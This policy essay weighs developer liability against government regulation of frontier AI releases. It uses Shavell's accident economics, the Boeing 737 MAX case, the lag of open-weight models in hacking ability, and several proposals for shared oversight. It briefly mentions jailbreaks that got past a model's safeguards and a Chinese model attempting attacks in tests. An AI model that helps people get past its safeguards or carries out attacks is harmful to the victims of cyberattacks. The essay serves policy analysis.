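Whether to trust a company or regulate it is an old problem in the economics of accidents. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) compares two ways to control a danger. Under liability, a company decides how careful to be and pays for the harm it causes, while under safety regulation it has to meet the state's requirements before it goes ahead. Shavell named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

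For frontier models, the company's ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit both favour regulation. OpenAI's framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which few companies could pay for. The victims of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Running costs usually favour liability, because nobody goes to court until something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone. But only a few companies release frontier models, so checking each release would cost little compared with the possible damage.

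The developers' strongest argument is that they know more about their models than a regulator does. A regulator that doesn't understand a model may block it when it is harmless or allow its release when it is dangerous. Shavell's factors leave out whether the people deciding are impartial and whether they have the right to decide, both of which matter a great deal in this dispute.

### Knowledge of the model

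The developer trained the model, sees how customers use it, and can test it with the safeguards off and no time limit. Outside testers usually get a few days or weeks.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the risks are spread across all companies. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard, and the best it can choose is one that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones spend too little. Laws that cover AI models based on their training computation have a similar flaw.

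A regulator can reduce this ignorance by testing each model. The UK AI Security Institute got further with Fable 5 than the outside hackers in Anthropic's bounty programme, so a public body can evidently find things that a developer's own arrangements miss. But testing requires access and skilled staff. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of AI development, argues that regulators cannot verify companies' safety claims. It proposes that developers keep comprehensive safety documentation, which would help a regulator with enough experts to read it.

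The US government may not have enough money to judge. Its model-testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). Its British counterpart gets about $80 million a year. Anthropic offered its Project Glasswing partners more than that in usage credits.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. One was hired in April 2026 and fired within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was running both. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

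The clearest difference between Britain and the United States is that outsiders can learn more about the British government's testing. The UK institute's results on Mythos Preview are public, and the head of its red team has publicly described its work on Fable 5. CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is public only because Anthropic reported it.

The US government can do more than CAISI's budget suggests. The NSA has far greater resources, but it helps review models only for hacking risks. The government has fewer resources for assessing biological risks or models that act outside their instructions. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even in a task as simple as booking a flight. He said that checking whether the agent booked the right flight isn't enough,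 because it may have made a serious mistake along the way that a tester can find only by going through every step.

Kapoor's point applies to developers too, because they know more about their models than anyone else, but even they don't know enough about agents. On present evidence, developers are much better placed than governments to measure a model, though the British institute shows that a government can become good enough to catch some of the developers' mistakes. The American centre would struggle to do the same with its current budget.

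### Knowledge of threats

The government is better placed than the developer to know who might misuse a model. Its intelligence agencies track hostile states and criminal groups, and it knows how vulnerable its own systems are. It can also examine models from several competing developers, who don't show each other their unreleased work.

In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell considered a similar case, in which the harm from an accident depends partly on the company's own circumstances, which only the company knows, and partly on a factor common to all companies, which only the regulator knows. If companies underestimate the common factor, they take even less care than their weak incentives already lead them to take, and the regulator can correct this by raising the standard. If they overestimate it, their error partly makes up for the weak incentives.

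For AI, this means an official with good intelligence may be right to demand more caution than the developer thinks necessary. But Shavell's regulator knows the hidden part for certain, while real intelligence is often incomplete or wrong. If officials keep it secret, nobody outside government can correct their mistakes. Developers also know some things about threats that the government doesn't, because they can see what people try to do with their models.

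Officials could often tell the developer what they know, but in June Anthropic apparently never learned why they considered the jailbreak a national security threat. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share even with staff who have security clearances. The government then has to make the decision itself, at least for a short time, because it would be hard to justify leaving it to a company that cannot see the evidence.

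### The right incentives

Someone who knows the risk may still decide badly if other people bear most of the cost. In Shavell's 1983 model, society is best off when a company chooses the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

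where *q* is the probability that someone sues it after the harm and *y* is the value of its assets. It pays for the harm or hands over everything it owns, whichever is less. If it might escape a lawsuit, or if the harm exceeds its assets, it takes too little care.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a firm $300 million and benefit its users by another $50 million, but carries a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $400 million, so the release would leave society $50 million worse off on average. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of any loss, its expected share is $40 million. It therefore expects to gain $260 million and releases the model.

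If the chance of disaster is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and releasing the model would bring society a net gain of $250 million. A regulator that counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the benefit would still refuse, because it would weigh $35 million of benefit against $100 million of harm. It may count this way because the public would blame it for a disaster but would never notice the benefits of a model that was not released.

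| Chance of the loss | Society's expected gain | Firm's expected gain | Gain as the regulator counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$50 million | $260 million | −$365 million |
| 0.5% | $250 million | $290 million | −$65 million |

In this example, society should accept the release if the chance of the loss is below 1.75%. The firm would release at any chance below 15%, and the regulator would refuse at any chance above 0.175%. Moving the decision from the firm to the regulator would therefore prevent reckless releases when the chance is between 1.75% and 15%, but cause needless refusals when it is between 0.175% and 1.75%.

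#### Correcting the firm

The firm would change its mind at 2% if it had to bear more than $15 billion, or three quarters of the loss. The remedy depends on why it bears so little now. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell explains that courts can raise damages to make up for the chance that a company escapes liability. If the firm had only a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, damages of ten times the harm would restore the right incentive. Here that would be $200 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

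If the firm bears only a tenth of the loss because it has just $2 billion, raising damages has no effect. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell lists several remedies, including safety regulation and a rule that companies must have a minimum level of assets before they engage in a harmful activity. If the law required the firm to show that it could pay the full $20 billion, it could buy insurance to do so. An insurer that knew the risk and charged a fair price would charge $400 million if the risk were 2%, and the firm would not release the model. If the risk were 0.5%, the insurer would charge $100 million, and the firm would release the model with an expected profit of $200 million. The insurance requirement would lead to the right decision in both cases.

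This solution requires the insurer to know whether the chance is 2% or 0.5%, and nobody knows that for a new frontier model. A tax equal to the expected harm would not require the firm to have large assets, but the government would need the same estimate to set it.

Full liability would also make the firm slightly too cautious, though this error is small compared with the one it replaces. The firm would still ignore the users' $50 million, so it would refuse to release the model at any chance above 1.5%, although society would accept up to 1.75%.

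The firm's incentives also affect how much it spends on safeguards. Suppose a better classifier costs $100 million and would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. That reduction would be worth $300 million to society but only $30 million to the firm, so a firm free to decide would not buy the classifier.

As Shavell notes, most US accident law uses the negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was less careful than the courts require. A company that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it does too much of the risky activity. A developer with reasonable safeguards might therefore have no reason to ask whether it should release the model at all. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would correct this, but it applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

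Developers can reply that a tenth is too low. At its current valuation, OpenAI could probably find $20 billion, and a company that caused a disaster would also lose customers and staff. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models to their own disadvantage. The objection is fair for a harm of $20 billion. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and its value might collapse just as victims were seeking compensation.

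*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises two further concerns about incentives in the AI industry. First, a serious accident might damage the reputation of every developer, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of nuclear energy. The company that took the risk would then bear only part of the damage to the industry. Second, a developer might become too big to fail, and would have less reason to be careful if it expected the government to rescue it.

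#### Correcting the regulator

At a true chance of 0.5%, the regulator would make the right decision if it counted at least 29% of the benefit. If it counted all of the benefit, it would get both cases right. A law could require the regulator to weigh what users would lose, give reasons for a refusal and decide by a deadline, and a court could overturn refusals that ignored the benefits. Such a law would not help if the regulator overestimated the danger. If the true chance were 0.5% but the regulator believed it was 2%, it would refuse even if it counted every benefit.

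Officials don't always favor caution, either. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said that "the goal is to make sure that we continue to win", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He argued against a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on. An official with that goal could easily count all the benefits of releasing a model but miss some of the harm.

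Shavell generally recommended using both liability and regulation when companies and regulators are both imperfect. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. This works only if companies expect to pay for a substantial part of the harm they cause. If they would pay very little, liability adds nothing and regulation is the only safeguard, even if the regulator knows less than the companies do.

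### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have tried to combine a company's knowledge with public authority. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers act on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check whether designs meet the FAA's requirements, but Boeing still pays them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

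The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the MCAS software got past the regulator. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. In 2013 one authorised representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and the software activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design adequately, and the same problems later contributed to both crashes.

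Boeing also had a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the FAA this result, and no rule required it to.

Boeing was under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, so it had reason to avoid delays. But FAA management was also at fault. Several career officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect safety concerns to be addressed, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason not to report problems.

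Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they had political reasons to criticize a regulator under a Republican president. But they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and many of the most damaging details come from Boeing's own documents. According to Good Morning America, the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told a House hearing in December 2019 that the certification system was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve. His view has some support, because the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers during two decades in which flying became much safer.

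The Boeing case gives reasons to doubt both AI developers and governments as judges. Boeing knew far more about its aircraft than the FAA did, and commercial pressure kept some of that knowledge from the people who needed it. An AI developer that tests its own model and reports the results could also withhold information, even if its individual engineers are honest. The FAA failed despite having legal authority, long experience and established standards, and a new AI regulator would start with much less.

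The case also shows the value of a regulator being able to withdraw a product. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, although China, the European Union and Canada had acted first. If the FAA had needed Boeing's agreement, the aircraft might have flown for longer.

### Favouritism and capture

Companies fear that officials will use safety powers to punish firms they dislike. Critics of the industry fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Both dangers are serious, and current American arrangements make both easier, though people who worry about one sometimes treat the other as an excuse.

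Anthropic has reason to worry about punishment. One court found that the government wanted to make an example of it by designating it a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Every frontier model has jailbreaks, so an official can treat a company unfairly without inventing a danger, by judging its jailbreaks more strictly than other companies'. The public then loses access to a useful product, and other developers learn to keep quiet about their problems.

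The evidence of capture is also mixed but hard to ignore. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) points out that when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. A testing centre with those instructions may hesitate to publish results that would help foreign regulators restrict an American model. It also depends on developers for access to their models. This doesn't prove that anyone has softened a finding, but outsiders have had little chance to check since the centre stopped publishing reports.

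Recent changes at the centre illustrate both fears. In October CNA reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had already invited to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

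There is a reasonable case for moving the testers closer to the president, since they may get more attention and money there and their results are more likely to influence decisions. But the White House could also ask them to soften a report to please the industry, or to look for a reason to punish a company. Neither request would be easy to detect while the reports are unpublished.

Developers can show favouritism too. A company that decides who gets a restricted model first can favour its investors and best customers or exclude a rival. This is ordinary in business, but it matters more when early access determines who can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. But a developer can't fine or prosecute a company, so on this point an unfair government is the greater danger to any one firm. Capture mainly harms the public, who may not learn about it until after an accident.

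### The right to decide

Developers have a respectable claim to decide. They built the model with their own money, and in a free country a company normally doesn't need permission to sell something. Customers who dislike its decisions can go elsewhere. Shavell's analysis supports part of this argument. He reasons that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the company has a reason to make it safer even without liability.

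The argument fails for people who are not customers. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, and the developer's customers have little reason to pay extra to protect the hospital. The developer can say with authority what its model can do, but that gives it no special authority over how much danger strangers should accept so that it can sell the model. An elected government has a much better claim to decide that, and the only good reply I see for developers is that the government may decide badly.

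The government's claim to judge is strongest when it acts under a law and explains its decisions. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test, publishing the results and setting national standards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that decisions about AI models should likewise be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". He objected that the administration treats model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and executive discretion and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

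By this standard, the June directive had little more legitimacy than a company's private decision. The officials served under an elected president, but they gave no public reasons and relied on a law that may not have covered the model. The September accord has a similar weakness, because the administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Kupor has said that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", and MeriTalk reports that his task force is considering how officials could verify safety claims independently.

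Even a lawful American decision would give no say to many of the people it affects. British hospitals lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else, and attacks carried out with an American model would also harm people outside the United States. People abroad can't vote for the American officials who decide or for Anthropic's board.

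## What does one country's decision achieve when similar models appear elsewhere?

Foreign developers don't need the US government's permission to release a model. When the government or an American company holds a model back, it delays the spread of a dangerous ability only until someone else releases a model with the same ability.

When one company withholds a model, a competitor can release a similar one within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. A government can restrain both companies at once, which may delay the release of such models until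 a foreign developer catches up. Chinese companies are the most likely to do so, and several of them publish their models' weights.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model (one whose weights are private) scored at least as well. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The lag shows how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's score. It predicts when an open model will match Fable 5 only if open models keep improving at the same pace as closed ones.

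Epoch AI combines a model's test results into a single score for general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

The British institute tested two models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro (from DeepSeek, another Chinese company), and measured only their hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The models also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse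 than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new, so its lag on this test was longer than the "4 to 7 months" in the institute's summary.

The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry published for Epoch AI on 16 October, gives a newer estimate that is longer again, for the GLM-5.3 model Z.ai released in August. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened.

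| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2), over 7 months (V4-Pro) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |

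The true lag could be longer than any of these. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, although poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the private-test gap.

On some tasks, Chinese models may not lag behind American ones at all. In November the security company A Security planted flaws in purpose-built web applications and gave seven models the same leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. This was one company's test of its own system, with only 14 flaws in each set of applications. But a government that restricted an American model because it could find such flaws would gain little or no time.

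### How long did the head start from Mythos Preview last?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The best evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

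Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to warn about open models. Other testers were more reserved. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the leading models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 probably equalled Mythos Preview at writing certain attacks and was weaker overall. That may be enough to end the head start for software vulnerable to those attacks.

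The change was also abrupt, so an average lag is a poor guide to when a particular ability will spread. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same 41 Chrome flaws. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models managed this on 20 of the flaws on average. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks, so defenders had less time than anyone relying on that result would have expected.

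A rival's progress may also depend on what American companies release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. That would make sense if safeguards on American models blocked the answers a rival needed to copy. If so, restricting a model may slow its competitors as well as its users.

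### What is a delay worth?

How much a delay helps depends mostly on how fast defenders work. If they fix *r* flaws a month and an equally capable model appears elsewhere after *L* months, they can fix up to *r* × *L* flaws before attackers get similar help. Suppose a new model can find 5,000 serious flaws and its developer has a five-month lead. If defenders fix 800 a month, 1,000 are left when the rival model arrives. If they fix 50 a month, 4,750 are left. In the slower case, the delay still postpones attacks, but nearly all the flaws are still there for attackers to find.

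Open-source software has been closer to the slow case. Between April and early November, maintainers patched about 90 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them each month. At that rate, the rest would take another four years. Mozilla has paid staff and fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, so its users gained much more from the same head start than people who rely on volunteer-maintained software.

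A repair protects people only after they install it. Mozilla publishes its fixes in the source code before they reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, used GLM-5.3 to do this for six consecutive Firefox releases. Each cost about $1,000, after they had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The Firefox attacks also relied on another flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired, and similar attempts on Chrome failed. Still, a head start can be wasted if users get their updates slowly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster.

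Delay also deprives people of a useful model. It helps most when defenders have the model and attackers don't. Project Glasswing aimed for this, but the June order initially took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders as well.

The order lasted 18 days, about a seventh of a four-month lag or a twelfth of a seven-month one. On the fourth day, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The US testing centre CAISI rated that model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it did not replace Fable 5. But if Anthropic was right that smaller models already had the abilities Amazon's jailbreak had exposed, no one needed a replacement for Fable 5 to get them.

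The suspension was worth very little as a head start, because eighteen days do little against an ability that is spreading everywhere. It did give Anthropic time to train a better classifier. It would have been worth more if officials had used it to harden government systems, or if they really had evidence that a hostile group was using one of the models, since eighteen days can be enough to shut out a known intruder.

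### What the cut-off meant abroad

The order cut off allies, including British hospitals, along with adversaries. Foreign defenders may also have waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter that lifted the controls on 30 June still confined the model to approved US organisations.

An allied government that depends on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight. It could build its own, which is very expensive at the frontier, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. The British institute lists this second option among the benefits of open models, since the developer can't alter or withdraw a copy that someone else holds. Open models are also cheap to use. One long run on the institute's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

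Cutting off foreign customers gives them a reason to adopt Chinese models, since the strongest open models are Chinese. In July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Chinese models often have weaker safeguards, and Kimi K3's, for example, did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. If foreign customers switched, the US government would have less influence over how they use AI than it had before the order.

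### Open weights need an earlier decision

No company or government can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. A government could punish companies that host the model, but private copies would still work.

The decision about open weights therefore has to come before publication, and the tests have to cover what people could turn the model into. Testing a model with its safeguards in place provides little evidence about how it will behave once a user removes them. The developer of a hosted model can plan to correct mistakes after release, but an open model needs a larger margin for error because attackers will still have it when better tools and techniques exist.

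Two Chinese developers have made decisions of this kind. Z.ai used its two-week delay to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still concluded that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards, which suggests that the delay, at the end of development, came too late or was too short.

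Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without these precautions. The model still beat its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would let it publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed model, even if only vetted customers could use the closed model for hacking.

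The US government's voluntary review may not help with open-weight models, because it reportedly does not cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web. Even if it covered American ones, it would not affect GLM-5.3.

### Is restraint by one country futile?

Some people conclude that one country achieves little by withholding a model. They argue that a foreign rival catches up within months, before most of the software flaws are fixed, and that in the meantime the country's own companies lose customers and its defenders lose a tool. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, adds that open models help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's release lent credibility to both sides of the argument about open models.

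The futility argument is strong against withholding an ability that other models already have, and against a long ban that nobody uses to prepare. It is weaker against a few months of staged access, which let Mozilla fix flaws in its browser. The benefit can outlast the arrival of a rival model, because flaws that users have patched stay patched. In the same Next Web article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The hospital would benefit from five more months only if someone helped it use them.

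Others conclude that restraint is worthwhile and that states should agree to match it. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, denies that closed models are inherently safer but wants countries to cooperate on the growing risks. An agreement would address the main weakness of acting alone. If American and Chinese developers both waited before releasing models with a certain ability, the time available would depend on how long repairs take rather than how quickly a competitor catches up.

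China seems to have some interest in this. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems, a worry much like the one American officials had about Mythos. The proposal's effect would depend greatly on whether publishing weights counted as an export, since US rules exempt published software.

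An agreement about open weights would be fairly easy to monitor, because publication is public and other countries would notice a breach within hours. A promise not to use the same models secretly for espionage would be much harder to check, and each government would have reason to suspect the other of keeping its best hacking model for itself.

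## How could the decision be shared between companies and government?

Most proposals for sharing the decision separate the people who test a model from the people who can stop it, but they differ on whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei argues that the government should have that power. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered his company's model offline.

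### A power to block, tied to outside testing

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if built badly. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

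A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and have an independent evaluator check its work. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the most capable models, question the company and publish its own opinion.

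A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator concluded that a model, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on new releases until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy. For imminent dangers, they could allow provisional orders, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk and give developers a fast judicial review.

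This arrangement is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because nobody has to approve each model before its launch. Amazon's report on Fable 5 could not have triggered an order by itself, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and therefore not an independent evaluator. But the third violation might have been a problem for Anthropic, because the UK AI Security Institute had only a short time to test the model.

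Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement protects companies from an unfair official, but it also keeps the agency from acting on what the government knows best. An agency with good intelligence about an attacker, for example, could do nothing until an evaluator agreed with it. The government could brief an evaluator in secret or evaluate models itself, which Anthropic hopes it will eventually be able to do. But if the government did its own evaluations, it would both identify the danger and act on it, so the restriction would protect companies much less.

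Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly address this, since a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. The choice of tests is a more serious concern. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a rival plan from OpenAI, argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If the largest developers design the tests, even a neutral law will tend to favor them. Khan would let companies contribute expertise but leave the final text to a public body, which would publish its methods and have others validate them.

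### Limits on emergency orders

Amodei's plan mainly adds duties for developers, while the Atlantic Council plan, written after the June order, mainly limits what officials can do. Under the latter, the Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model already on sale, specifying which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency instead of a bug to patch, how much notice the developer gets, and how it can appeal. Congress would then write the criteria into law. CAISI would test models, and BIS could restrict one only if CAISI had made a written finding against it.

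Before suspending public access to a model in an emergency, the executive branch would also need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The June directive reached Anthropic on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Under this plan, the committees would have had the finding by Sunday 14 June, four days before members of the House wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the facts behind his order. The time limit would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner, because the order would have lapsed on 12 July and the secretary lifted it on 30 June. But it might have improved Anthropic's position in the talks, because the company made promises about future models without knowing when the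 order would end.

The written finding would have mattered much more. Nobody has published evidence that the jailbreak harmed anyone, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the original safeguards. Officials could honestly have described the harm as broad and ongoing only if they had secret evidence that a hostile group was already using one of the models. Without such evidence, they would have had to either persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 or leave it on sale.

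Requiring the government to show ongoing harm would also rule out some sensible orders, since the reason to withdraw a model is usually to prevent harm. If officials learned that criminals were sharing a universal jailbreak, they couldn't order the model withdrawn until the attacks had begun. Congress could solve this by adding imminent harm to the test, as the FRONTIER Act does, though officials would then have more room to stretch the definition.

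A written finding is also less trustworthy if its author isn't independent. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wants an order could pressure the staff who have to justify it. Telling Congress gives some protection, because members of both parties could question the testers in a closed session.

### Would companies stop sharing?

If a developer shows CAISI a worrying result, CAISI may use it to justify an order. The Atlantic Council accepts that companies may share less for this reason, and suggests that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

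Sharing the decision works for a model on public sale, which the government can test for itself. It is harder before release, when officials see only what the developer gives them. Congress could require disclosure. Anthropic's framework would make developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, prohibit misleading statements and protect employees who report concerns. It would also exempt the incident reports from public records laws, so that companies would not have to fear bad publicity from filing them.

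These rules make it riskier for a company to hide a result, but the company can still avoid looking for one. Anthropic's former pledge to pause created the same temptation. No proposal removes this problem entirely, but it would be smaller if testers had no power to block a release, or if they worked inside the company and could find the evidence themselves.

### Private verifiers

California has chosen testers with no power over releases. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

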